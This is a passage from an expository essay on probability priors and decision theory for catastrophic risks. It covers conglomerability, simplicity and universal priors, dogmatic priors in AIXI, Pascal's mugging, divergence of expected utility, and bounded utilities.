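Suppose now that the numbers stand for failures, and that a safeguard would block every failure numbered 20 or higher, each of which causes a loss of 50. Before seeing any failure, the agent gives these a combined probability of just over 1/2, so the safeguard is worth about 25 to it. After seeing one failure, it is certain of B, and the safeguard is worth only about 0.00005 for the next failure from the same source. All the extra caution came from hypothesis A, so it disappears whichever failure the agent sees first. If the agent instead learns only that the number is at least 20, it favours A by about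 a million to one, even though learning the exact number would make it certain of B.

Probability theorists call this a failure of conglomerability. Take a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. A probability function is conglomerable over that list if, whenever an event's probability given each possibility lies within some range, its unconditional probability lies within that range too. In Dubins's example, the probability of A is 0 given any number, but its unconditional probability is 1/2. Countably additive probability functions are conglomerable over every countable list. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, a probability function that is finitely but not countably additive fails to be conglomerable over at least one countable list.

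De Finetti conceded that the example looks paradoxical, but held that such surprises "are called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also suggested choosing a cut-off and betting on B if the number is at or below it and on A if it is above. By the agent's own prior, this rule with a cut-off of 19 picks the wrong hypothesis about once in two million times, whereas always betting on B is wrong half the time. The rule is sensible, but an agent that follows it no longer acts on the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives it. There is no best cut-off, since a higher one always does slightly better. De Finetti's defenders can also reply with another result of Schervish and colleagues, that countably additive probabilities can fail to be conglomerable too, over uncountable lists.

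Howson concluded in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) that a reasoner who accepts only finite additivity must give up Bayesian updating as a general rule. In his 2024 paper he called this "a strategy of despair", since updating is how a Bayesian learns from experience. He proposed instead the rule that if each of countably many statements has probability 1, then so does the statement that they are all true. This rule is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson defended it by an old principle of logic, that whatever follows from certainties is itself certain. The defence appeals to a standard de Finetti accepted, since he regarded consistency as a matter of logic.

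The rule excludes the fair lottery. Each ticket has probability 1 of losing, so by the rule the probability that they all lose must also be 1, yet one ticket has to win. The rule also excludes spreading a probability of 0.01 evenly over the failures, because an agent certain that each failure will not happen would have to be certain that none will. In Dubins's example, the statement "if the number is n, then A is false" has probability 1 for every n. Together, these statements imply that A is false, so A cannot have a probability of 1/2.

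A defender of the lottery can deny that probability 1 means certainty here. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose, yet one will win, and the infinite lottery is arguably the extreme case of this. Howson's rule also has to be limited to countable collections, since a point chosen from an interval misses each particular location with probability 1 but still lands somewhere. Howson defends this limit by arguing that measurements only narrow a quantity down to an interval, and that nobody can divide an interval into more than countably many smaller ones. He leaves open whether we should also adopt countable additivity.

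### Infinitesimal probabilities

Wenmackers and Horsten agree with de Finetti that a lottery should be fair, but they object to giving every ticket probability 0 when one of them has to win. They instead give each ticket the same infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The real numbers contain no infinitesimals, but non-standard analysis, a branch of mathematics, provides a larger consistent system that does. With a suitably generalised form of addition, the ticket probabilities add up to 1.

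This prior treats all the tickets equally and rules none of them out. Unlike the prior with zeros, it also lets an agent prefer a procedure without failure 7 to an otherwise identical one that is exposed to it. Wenmackers and Horsten accept that renumbering the tickets can change the probabilities of infinite sets. They argue that no account of an infinite lottery can keep every intuition about finite ones, and they would rather give up the intuition that renumbering makes no difference than give up fairness.

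The improvement is small for a cautious agent, because an infinitesimal is below every positive real ε. Multiplying it by any finite loss gives an infinitesimal expected loss, which cannot outweigh even a gain of a billionth. Evidence that favours failure 7 by a million to one makes its probability about a million times larger, but still infinitesimal. One could choose an infinitesimal ε and say that every catastrophe reaches it, but that floor would only break ties.

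The earlier objections also apply to infinitesimal probabilities, almost unchanged. Alexander Pruss pointed out that in Dubins's example, observing any number now leaves A with an infinitesimal probability instead of 0, so the reasoner still knows in advance that it will almost entirely abandon A. Easwaran adapted his comparison of lotteries from an argument Pruss had made against infinitesimals, which works because every ticket's infinitesimal chance is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ.

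### Priors that a computer can hold

A designer would also have trouble programming a merely finitely additive prior. Lopez-Wild (2026) proves in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that no merely finitely additive probability measure is computable on a space where countably many basic events generate all the others. A measure is computable, roughly, if a program can calculate its values to any requested accuracy. A program could store the rule that every finite set of failures has probability 0, but that rule leaves out other probabilities, such as that of the even-numbered failures.

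Lopez-Wild concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for agents with limited reasoning ability, because nobody ought to hold beliefs that no computer could represent. De Finetti's defenders can reply that a belief may be rational even if no machine can compute it. That does not help someone building an AI system, who needs a prior that a computer can work with.

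## Dividing the probability among the catastrophes

A designer who keeps countable additivity has a fixed total probability to divide among the failures, which is 0.01 in the running example. Giving failure 7 a larger share means taking probability from other failures or from the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. The designer can divide the total according to how simple each failure is, make the weights shrink as slowly as possible, or give more probability to the failures that would do the most harm.

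### More for simpler hypotheses

In joint papers around 1920, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch developed an argument for favouring simple hypotheses. Jeffreys (1931), in *Scientific Inference*, illustrates it with a body rolling down a slope. Someone measures how far it has rolled every five seconds for half a minute, and each time the distance in centimetres equals the square of the time in seconds, divided by 5. Any physicist would expect the same formula to hold at 18 seconds, but infinitely many other formulas fit all seven measurements and give different distances at that time.

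All these formulas predicted the measurements equally well, so the physicist's confidence must come from the prior. If every law started with the same probability, infinitely many would still fit the data after any number of measurements, and none would ever become credible. Jeffreys concluded that the prior probabilities must form an infinite series that adds up to 1, with simpler laws earlier in the series. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) quotes his later wording of this "simplicity postulate": "the simpler laws have the greater prior probabilities".

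Jeffreys wrote laws as differential equations with whole-number coefficients, and measured each equation's complexity m by adding its order, its degree and the sizes of its coefficients. Only finitely many equations have any given complexity. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he later suggested weights of 2⁻ᵐ or 6/(π²m²), because both series have finite sums, but pointed out that m is hard to define.

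A reasoner needs unequal weights to learn general laws at all, which is a strong point in the argument's favour. However, these weights give little probability to near-copies of trusted laws. If we change a constant in a law from 2 to 2.000001, clearing the fraction produces coefficients in the millions, and the new law lands far down the list. Jeffreys welcomed this, because it let physicists extend a simple law to the centre of the Earth or the distant past. But if a material obeys a familiar law up to some untested load and then breaks, the full law it follows is also complicated, and so gets a low prior probability.

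In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff replaced equations with computer programs. The complexity K(H) of a hypothesis H is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Its weight in the universal prior is

w(H) = 2^(−K(H))

These weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin for each bit, a program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), and no sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs.

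This prior covers every computable hypothesis, and it predicts well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem that the number of wrong predictions on any computable sequence of 0s and 1s is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. But the prior gives much less probability to catastrophes with long descriptions. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe gets about one in a million, and one that takes 40 bits gets about one in a trillion. In the earlier example of a machine with 20 switches, "all switches off" has a short description, but specifying a typical setting takes about 20 bits on top of describing the machine. A failure that depends on an unlucky coincidence of details therefore gets little probability, although accidents in complicated systems often happen that way.

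### Weights that shrink slowly

A designer can instead choose weights that fall more slowly than by halving. In *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen (1983) proposed a default prior over the whole numbers, for use when one has no information about which number to expect. He based it on the number of bits needed to write down each number.

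The ideal codeword for an event with probability p has −log₂ p bits, so codeword lengths correspond to probabilities. Merhav (2026), in *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers*, explains that any code which lists the whole numbers from shortest codeword to longest needs at least log₂ n bits for the number n. A length of exactly log₂ n bits would correspond to a probability of 1/n, but the numbers on an endless list cannot all have that probability because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Efficient codes use slightly more than log₂ n bits, so the corresponding probabilities fall slightly faster than 1/n.

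Rissanen's weight for n is about 1/(2.865 × n × log n × log log n × …), where the logarithms are base 2 and the product continues only while the factors exceed 1. The table applies three priors to the running example, each scaled so that the failures have a total probability of 0.01.

| Prior | Failures at or above one in a million | Probability of failure 1,000,000 | Combined probability of all later failures |
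|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 13 | about 10^−301,032 | about 10^−301,032 |
| 0.01/(n(n+1)) | 99 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| Rissanen's | 121 | about 1 in 56 billion | about 0.0018 |

Rissanen's prior gives distant failures far more probability than halving does, while taking little from the early ones. Failure 1 gets about 0.0035, compared with 0.005 under halving. But testing then lowers the agent's estimate of the risk much less. If engineers rule out the first million failures one by one, the probability that the procedure fails drops only from 0.01 to about 0.0018.

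Rissanen's prior puts about 13% of the budget on failures numbered above 2^65,536, and writing down the number of a typical failure in that region would take at least eight kilobytes. Other priors shrink even more slowly. For any series with a finite sum, there is another with a finite sum whose terms are eventually larger, so no set of weights shrinks the slowest.

### More for greater harm

Assigning more probability to worse catastrophes raises the expected loss, even when the evidence doesn't suggest they are more likely. Suppose there are only two possible failures, with losses of 50 and 5,000, and the evidence gives no reason to think either more likely. Splitting the total probability of 0.01 evenly gives each failure a probability of 0.005 and an expected loss of 0.25 + 25 = 25.25 overall. Making the probabilities proportional to the losses gives the severe failure about 0.0099 and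 the mild one about 0.0001, which nearly doubles the expected loss to about 49.5.

The designer has counted severity twice, because expected utility already multiplies each probability by the loss. This leaves almost no protection against the mild failure. Another procedure that risks only the mild failure has an expected loss of 0.25 under the even split but about 0.005 under the new one, so the agent would run it for a gain of 0.01. The agent's probabilities are also no longer estimates of what will happen, so nobody can check them against a record of accidents.

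The method doesn't extend to an infinite list unless the losses shrink quickly. If every failure causes a loss of at least 50, weights proportional to the losses have an infinite sum, so they can't be scaled to add up to 0.01. The designer could still use severity to decide which failures come early on the list, but that would protect more against the failures the designer thought of first and less against later ones. Changing the utilities or the decision rule is a more open way to add caution about severe harm. If the losses grow along the list, the expected loss may also become infinite.

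### How far summing to 1 favours simplicity

Some people claim that a designer cannot avoid favouring simple hypotheses, because every prior over a countable list does so in the limit. *Blunt Razor*, a short LessWrong post, gives a precise version. If only finitely many hypotheses are simpler than any given one, then for any hypothesis H with positive probability, only finitely many others are either more complex and more probable than H, or simpler and less probable. This is because only finitely many hypotheses can be more probable than H, by result A, and only finitely many are simpler, by assumption.

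The proof is correct, but the claim is weak. As with result B, any particular hypothesis can still have a high probability, however complex it is, and the proof works with any ranking that puts only finitely many hypotheses before each one. A commenter on *A Proof of Occam's Razor* remarks that the same argument supports a razor based on "flubbity, or whatever". If we rank failures by the length of their shortest description in Finnish, every prior favours, in the same sense, failures that are easy to describe in Finnish.

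Even this weak claim fails when infinitely many hypotheses are equally simple. Belot, in *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?*, considers someone who always picks the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, and so prefers a straight line to a parabola when both fit. Suppose a prior gives the parabola y = x² a probability of 0.001. Infinitely many straight lines cross that parabola at two points, and by result A at most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 0.001 or more. So if the first two data points lie on the parabola, the line through them is nearly always less probable than the parabola. No countably additive prior can reproduce this rule.

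Belot also considers a reasoner who starts certain that the curve is a straight line and switches to a back-up prior over parabolas if the data refute that. Such a reasoner follows the rule, but would bet their life on a straight line before seeing any data, which he calls "absolutely mad". Jeffreys's definition of complexity avoids this problem by counting the size of the coefficients, so lines with large coefficients are complex too. The choice of definition also matters for catastrophes, because a bridge might collapse at any of infinitely many loads, and "it collapses at load x" looks equally simple for every x. A prior that gives one elaborate failure an appreciable probability must give nearly all of these simple failures a lower one.

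It is unclear whether simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for believing that they are, and attributes part of AI researchers' interest in simplicity to the need to limit computation. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that what counts as simple depends on one's perspective and prior beliefs. Solomonoff's prior has not settled the question either. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's objection that some arguments for the prior amount to assuming that the world is computable. A designer can still favour simple hypotheses because doing so lets an agent learn, but this gives no reason to think that complicated catastrophes are rare.

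### How much depends on the machine

The length of the shortest program for a hypothesis depends on the machine that runs it. If one machine can run another's programs with a translator of c bits, then the shortest program for any hypothesis is at most c bits longer on the first machine than on the second. This is the invariance theorem, and it implies that switching from the second machine to the first lowers no hypothesis's weight by more than a factor of 2^c.

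Changing the machine is tolerable when predicting a sequence, because it adds only a limited number of errors, but it may enormously change the weight of a single catastrophe. Suppose that on machine U the shortest program for some catastrophe has 100 bits, which gives it a weight of about 8 × 10^−31. Another machine, V, simulates this catastrophe if the first bit of a program is 1, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as U would. On V, the catastrophe's weight rises to 1/2, while every other hypothesis needs one extra bit and so loses at most half its weight.

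If the catastrophe causes a loss of 50 whenever the agent runs a procedure, it adds about 25 to the expected loss on V and almost nothing on U. An agent using V therefore turns down a gain of 1 from running the procedure, while an agent using U ignores the catastrophe. The invariance theorem permits far larger gaps. With a translator of 1,000 bits (125 bytes, or about a sentence of text), the probabilities on two machines can differ by a factor of about 10^301.

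V looks contrived, but it is hard to rule out such machines by defining a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller. He supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. One could instead allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

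### A prior that makes an agent obey

Leike and Hutter proved that choosing a machine that exaggerates dangers, though it might seem safe, can make an agent follow almost any policy. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history. Their result concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less.

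For any policy that a computer can follow and any small number ε, Leike and Hutter add one punishing world to the agent's prior. This world behaves as the original prior would predict until the agent departs from the policy, after which the reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives the punishing world an extra weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2.

While the agent obeys, the punishing world predicts everything exactly as well as the original prior does, so its share of the total weight stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% if ε is 0.01. Any disobedient action then has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, because it brings a reward only if the punishing world is not real. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even if another action would in fact earn far more.

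In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. This prior can keep the agent following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns 1/3 on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. They call such a prior dogmatic. It is still regular, because it gives every computable environment a positive weight. When ε is 0.01, the ordinary programs are only 7 bits longer on the corresponding machine.

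Giving more probability to the wrong catastrophe can also make an agent less careful about the failures its designer was worried about. Suppose the total probability of failure in the running example is 0.03. Running the procedure then has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the agent declines. Now suppose the prior also gives a probability of 0.02, taken from worlds where nothing is wrong, to a world in which the procedure is sound and declining causes a loss of 50. The expected payoff of running is still −0.5, but that of declining falls to −1, so the agent runs the procedure.

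Exploration can correct some of these errors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. An agent that disobeys once and survives learns that it isn't in the punishing world. But an agent can't safely test its fears of irreversible harm, since some of them are justified. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

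### Why data may leave a low prior low

Someone who finds the choice of prior arbitrary may hope that evidence will correct it. Dividing Bayes' rule for one hypothesis by Bayes' rule for another cancels P(E) and gives

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything that happens before a catastrophe, the first factor on the right is 1. The ratio of their probabilities then stays at its prior value until the catastrophe happens, however much data the agent collects.

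Suppose an agent runs a procedure every day and considers three hypotheses. The first is that the procedure never fails, which has a prior probability of 0.5. The second is that it works 1,000 times and then fails on run 1,001, which has a prior probability of one in two million. The third is that each run fails independently with probability 1%, which has the remaining prior probability. After 1,000 successful runs, the probability of the third hypothesis has fallen to about 0.00004. The probability of the second has roughly doubled, to about one in a million, but only because the third became less probable. The second is still exactly a million times less probable than the first.

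With a loss of 50, the expected loss on run 1,001 is less than 0.0001, so the agent runs the procedure for a gain of 1. If the procedure then fails, Bayes' rule correctly raises the probability of the hypothesis of failure on run 1,001 to about 70%, but only after the harm has occurred.

Small differences in prediction can make up for a low prior over time. If each observation raises the odds of a catastrophe hypothesis by 10%, initial odds of a million to one against it become even after about 145 observations. At 1% this takes about 1,400 observations, and at 0.1% about 14,000. The odds never change if the hypothesis and its rivals agree about everything the agent can observe before the catastrophe.

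### Do unprecedented catastrophes have a correct probability?

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* bases the claim in its title on the constant ratio. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same value given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because measurements of orbits bear directly on it. The chance that AI kills everyone is not, according to the essay, because another year without disaster fits both the theories that predict doom and those that predict safety.

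The essay treats each framework as a universal machine on which some futures have short programs and others have long ones. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 under a group of high-risk hypotheses and 0.01 under a low-risk group, and the evidence fits both equally well. If the high-risk group's description is ten bits shorter on one machine and the low-risk group's is ten bits shorter on another, the overall probability of catastrophe is about 0.90 on the first machine and 0.011 on the second. If the difference is only one bit, the probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.31. An agent that declines whenever the probability exceeds 0.02 would decline on both machines when the difference is one bit, but only on the first when it is ten.

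Further evidence may not bring different frameworks' risk estimates closer together. In one of the essay's examples, an AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. This raises the estimated risk in a framework centred on losing control of AI, but may lower it in one centred on how institutions respond, because the discovery may prompt governments to act. The essay adds that the event can be hard to define. If catastrophe means the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no finite stretch of history can show that the loss is permanent, and any program that classifies simulated futures after a finite time will misclassify some.

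The mathematics is sound where its assumptions hold, but the essay mostly assumes, rather than shows, that rival accounts of AI fit the evidence equally well. Its own example of the security flaws counts against the idea that we have no relevant evidence. If discovering the flaws raises the risk in some framework, that framework's dangerous hypotheses must have given the discovery a higher probability than its safe ones did. The essay also accepts that frameworks can't justify just any number, because the length of the translator between two frameworks limits how much they can disagree.

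The best reply appeals to shared mechanisms. People who have never seen an asteroid strike their planet can still estimate the danger of an approaching asteroid if they understand gravity, because falling stones and orbiting moons obey the same laws. Similarly, engineers can learn about an AI system's possible failures from how it was trained and how it behaves in tests. This reply is only as strong as the agreement on the mechanism. Nearly everyone agrees on the physics of asteroids, but much of the dispute about advanced AI is over the mechanism itself.

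Many catastrophes also have partial precedents. The Moon's craters are evidence of impacts larger than any in human history, and a new industrial process may share pumps and valves with old ones. In a discussion of *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, one participant observes that being unprecedented is a matter of degree, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unfamiliar events. The reply is that this record shows success only in some domains and up to some degree of precision, and that nobody knows how far it extends to advanced AI. On this view, the less familiar an event is, the wider the range of probabilities one should allow. That is more plausible than drawing a sharp line between events that have a correct probability and events that don't.

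Near misses can provide evidence before a catastrophe happens. Suppose a dangerous hypothesis gives a near miss a probability of 10% each year and a safe one gives it 1%. One near miss multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 10, while 20 years without one divide them by about 7. The essay similarly recommends that rival camps agree on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates, before anyone looks for it. One of its examples is sustained transmission between humans, which must come before a new pandemic.

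This works only for catastrophes that give warning. If the list also includes a version of the same catastrophe that produces no more near misses before it strikes than the safe hypothesis predicts, quiet years don't lower its probability relative to that hypothesis. In the example above, if the chance of a near miss is 1% per year under both the safe hypothesis and the sudden version, 20 quiet years leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged from the prior.

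## When losses grow faster than probabilities shrink

When every failure causes a loss of 50, the agent in the running example can ignore the far end of the list. Now suppose the losses grow along the list, while failure n keeps its probability of 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ.

If failure n causes a loss of 1.5ⁿ, failure 20 causes a loss of about 3,300 but adds only about 0.00003 to the expected loss. The expected loss from all the failures is 0.03, so the agent runs the procedure for its gain of 1. If failure n causes a loss of 2ⁿ, the doubling of the losses cancels the halving of the probabilities, and every failure adds exactly 0.01. The expected loss from the first hundred failures equals the gain, and the total grows without limit as more failures are included.

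| Failures counted | Expected loss if failure n costs 1.5ⁿ | If it costs 1.99ⁿ | If it costs 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First 50 | 0.030 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| First 100 | 0.030 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| First 200 | 0.030 | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| All | 0.030 | 1.99 | No limit |

With losses of 1.99ⁿ the sum is finite, but an analyst who stopped after 100 failures would get the decision wrong, because the cumulative expected loss passes 1 only at failure 140, which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

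Result B holds in all three cases, but with losses of 2ⁿ the tail's expected loss is infinite wherever the tail begins. An agent that maximises expected utility would then refuse the procedure, however large its finite gain. It would also rate a version with every failure half as likely as no better, because half of an infinite expected loss is still infinite.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) reduced this problem to a single encounter. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. A short program can compute even 3^^^^3, so the universal prior, which favours short programs, does not make the threat much less probable for involving so many people. The name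 refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God, but every quantity in the mugging is finite.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short philosophical dialogue, a mugger tries to talk Pascal into handing over his wallet. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the mugger would keep a promise, so the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that so large a repayment is much less likely. He is protected because his probabilities shrink as the promises grow. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger now only has to name a large enough reward, so he offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one. Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, so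 he hands over the wallet.

If Pascal made a mistake, it was to give every promise on an endless list the same minimum probability. Result A does not rule this out, because the promises are not mutually exclusive. The single hypothesis that the mugger can do anything supports all of them.

Pascal could correct for errors in his estimates. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, supposes that half of all muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest and the other half 10⁻²⁰, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If Pascal guesses the higher figure, an offer that seems worth 1.5 wallets is really worth about 0.75, so he should refuse it. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much for the offer to seem equally good, and that offer is really worth about 7,500 wallets. In a more realistic model, Russell finds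 that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. This protects him from an offer that seems to return a hundred times its price, but not from one that seems to return a thousand times. The correction is always finite, so a large enough offer can overcome it.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, because a reasoner can give the mugger's story a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸. Even a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives might not persuade the reasoner, because the story plausibly takes more than 332 bits to describe and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But this answer doesn't work for a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, since nobody can plausibly claim that the story takes 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe. His main concern was that, although a person would dismiss the mugger, an AI system that calculated in this way would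 let tiny differences between tiny probabilities override everything else.

### Why the sum diverges without a mugger

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that the problem affects a wide class of agents. The paper models the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number from the agent and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its hypothesis class contains every computable function that fits the results so far.

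The theorem assumes that the prior has a computable floor. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, a computer must be able to calculate from n a positive lower bound on the probability of the function that program n computes. This bound may shrink as n grows, so the assumption is much weaker than uniform caution. The universal prior satisfies it because specifying n takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits, which guarantees the function a weight of at least some positive constant divided by n².

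The theorem also assumes that utility is unbounded and that a program can find outputs whose utility, positive or negative, is provably as large as one likes.

De Blanc then defines a function that outgrows every computable one. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for input k, leaving out programs that never finish. Suppose some computable function exceeded B from some point on. Adding a constant would give a computable function F that exceeds B everywhere. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, some program outputs F(p) for every input, where p is the program's own number on the list. This program is among the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the claim that F exceeds B everywhere. So B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.

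The last step turns these record outputs into possible worlds. For each j, de Blanc takes the program that produced B(j) and builds a hypothesis that repeats all the known results but returns, for any new input, an output whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. This conversion is computable, so the new hypotheses' probabilities have a lower bound that shrinks no faster than some computable function of j. B(j) exceeds the reciprocal of that bound for infinitely many j, and for each of these the probability times the utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge, so the expected utility of entering k is undefined.

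Bounded utilities always give convergent sums, so De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities under such a prior if and only if it is bounded.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to agents that act and observe repeatedly, as the idealised agent AIXI does. Utility now depends on the agent's whole endless sequence of observations. If a program can recognise, from the beginnings of such sequences, utilities above any level, then every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded below in the same sense, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, it is undefined.

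Collecting more data doesn't make expected utility converge, because the worlds in the proof reproduce everything the agent has already seen, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probabilities. Comparing actions by the difference in their expected utilities doesn't solve the problem either. The worlds in the proof ignore the agent's actions, so they might be left out of the comparison, but the agent's hypothesis class also contains worlds that deliver a vast utility after one action and little after another. By the same argument, the difference between the two actions' expected utilities then fails to converge.

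### Which assumption to give up

De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on the agent's observations, and he calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption. This is like supposing that people care only about their perceptions of their families and friends. If utility depends on the world itself, the theorem doesn't apply, but the sum may still diverge. In the running example, the losses come from what the procedure does, whether or not the agent observes it. With losses of 2ⁿ, their expected total is infinite.

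Another possibility is a utility function that no computer can calculate. De Blanc's example defines the utility of a sequence of observations as the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the prior gives each program on a list half the weight of the one before, the program at position i can produce sequences whose utility is only about log₂ i, so the average utility is finite. (Under the universal prior, whose weights shrink more slowly, even this average is infinite.) But a safety engineer needs a measure of harm, and this function doesn't provide one, because an accident that injures twice as many people need not have a longer description.

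The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. Suppose failure n causes a loss of 2ⁿ. If the agent considers only the first 50 failures, its expected loss is 0.5 and it runs the procedure. If it considers the first 150, its expected loss is 1.5 and it declines. Whoever chooses the cutoff therefore determines what the agent does. Yudkowsky considers a related idea, giving less probability to worlds that take a lot of time or memory to compute. This would solve Pascal's mugging, but an agent with such a prior should also suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because that world would take less memory to compute.

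De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, since it guarantees convergence.

### Putting a ceiling on losses

Suppose the losses double along the list until they reach 2ᵏ and then stay there. Each of the first k failures adds 0.01 to the expected loss, and all the later ones together add another 0.01:

expected loss = 0.01k + 0.01 = 0.01(k + 1)

The expected loss equals the gain of 1 when k = 99. The agent therefore runs the procedure unless the ceiling is above 2⁹⁹, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ times the gain. Multiplying the ceiling by about a thousand adds only 0.1 to the expected loss, so the agent makes the same choice under almost any ceiling.

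Other choices depend much more on the ceiling. If the gain is only 0.1, a ceiling of 256 gives an expected loss of 0.09 and the agent runs the procedure. A ceiling of 1,024 gives 0.11 and it declines. The ceiling also matters more if losses grow faster than the probabilities shrink. If failure n costs 4ⁿ and the gain is again 1, the agent runs the procedure with a ceiling of 1,024, which gives an expected loss of 0.94, but declines with a ceiling of 4,096, which gives 1.90. Its choice changes although nobody has learned anything about the procedure. In such cases the person who sets the ceiling decides whether the procedure runs, even though the calculation seems to depend on the probabilities of failure. A reviewer should ask how the agent's choice changes when the ceiling is several times higher or lower.

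A ceiling on how much any reward can count protects Bostrom's Pascal only if it is low enough. If he thinks the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of delivering the reward, Pascal keeps his wallet as long as no reward counts for more than 10¹⁶ wallets. A mugger who seems slightly more honest, with a probability of 10⁻¹², can still get the wallet unless the ceiling is 10¹² wallets or lower.

A low ceiling also makes the agent careless about the largest harms. With a ceiling of 1,000, it would rather toss a coin between no loss and a loss of a million than accept a certain loss of 501. If a loss of 1,000 is unavoidable, it has no reason to stop the loss from growing to a million. If the losses are deaths, every death after the thousandth counts for nothing. A curve that approaches the ceiling gradually avoids the abrupt cutoff, but additional deaths still count for less and less. It is fairly easy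 to accept a limit on how much pleasure can improve one person's life, but harder to accept that a death matters less because many other people are dying too.

The best argument for a ceiling is that a utility function is supposed to represent preferences, so it is legitimate to change one that leads to actions nobody would endorse on reflection. Probabilities are supposed to reflect how the world is, so changing them to get a more comfortable decision is harder to justify.

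### Making vast influence improbable

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a change to the prior that has an independent justification, which is that few people can each be in a unique position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. If at most a handful of people can be mainly responsible for what happens to X people, a randomly chosen person has a probability of 1/X, up to a constant factor, of being one of them. The probability that one's choice matters this much therefore shrinks as fast as the number of people grows. Yudkowsky calls this reduction a leverage penalty.

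The obvious objection is that practically no evidence could overcome a probability of one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who tears open the sky to prove his powers, yet the victim still refuses to believe that a googolplex of lives is at stake. In another example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. Her colleague has to reject them because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, whose existence would depend on people alive today.

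The penalty still allows people to believe they have enormous influence over a smaller number of lives. Yudkowsky estimates that if about 100 billion humans determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ future lives, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits per second. For a googolplex of lives, the evidence needed would be about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, more than any human could ever receive.

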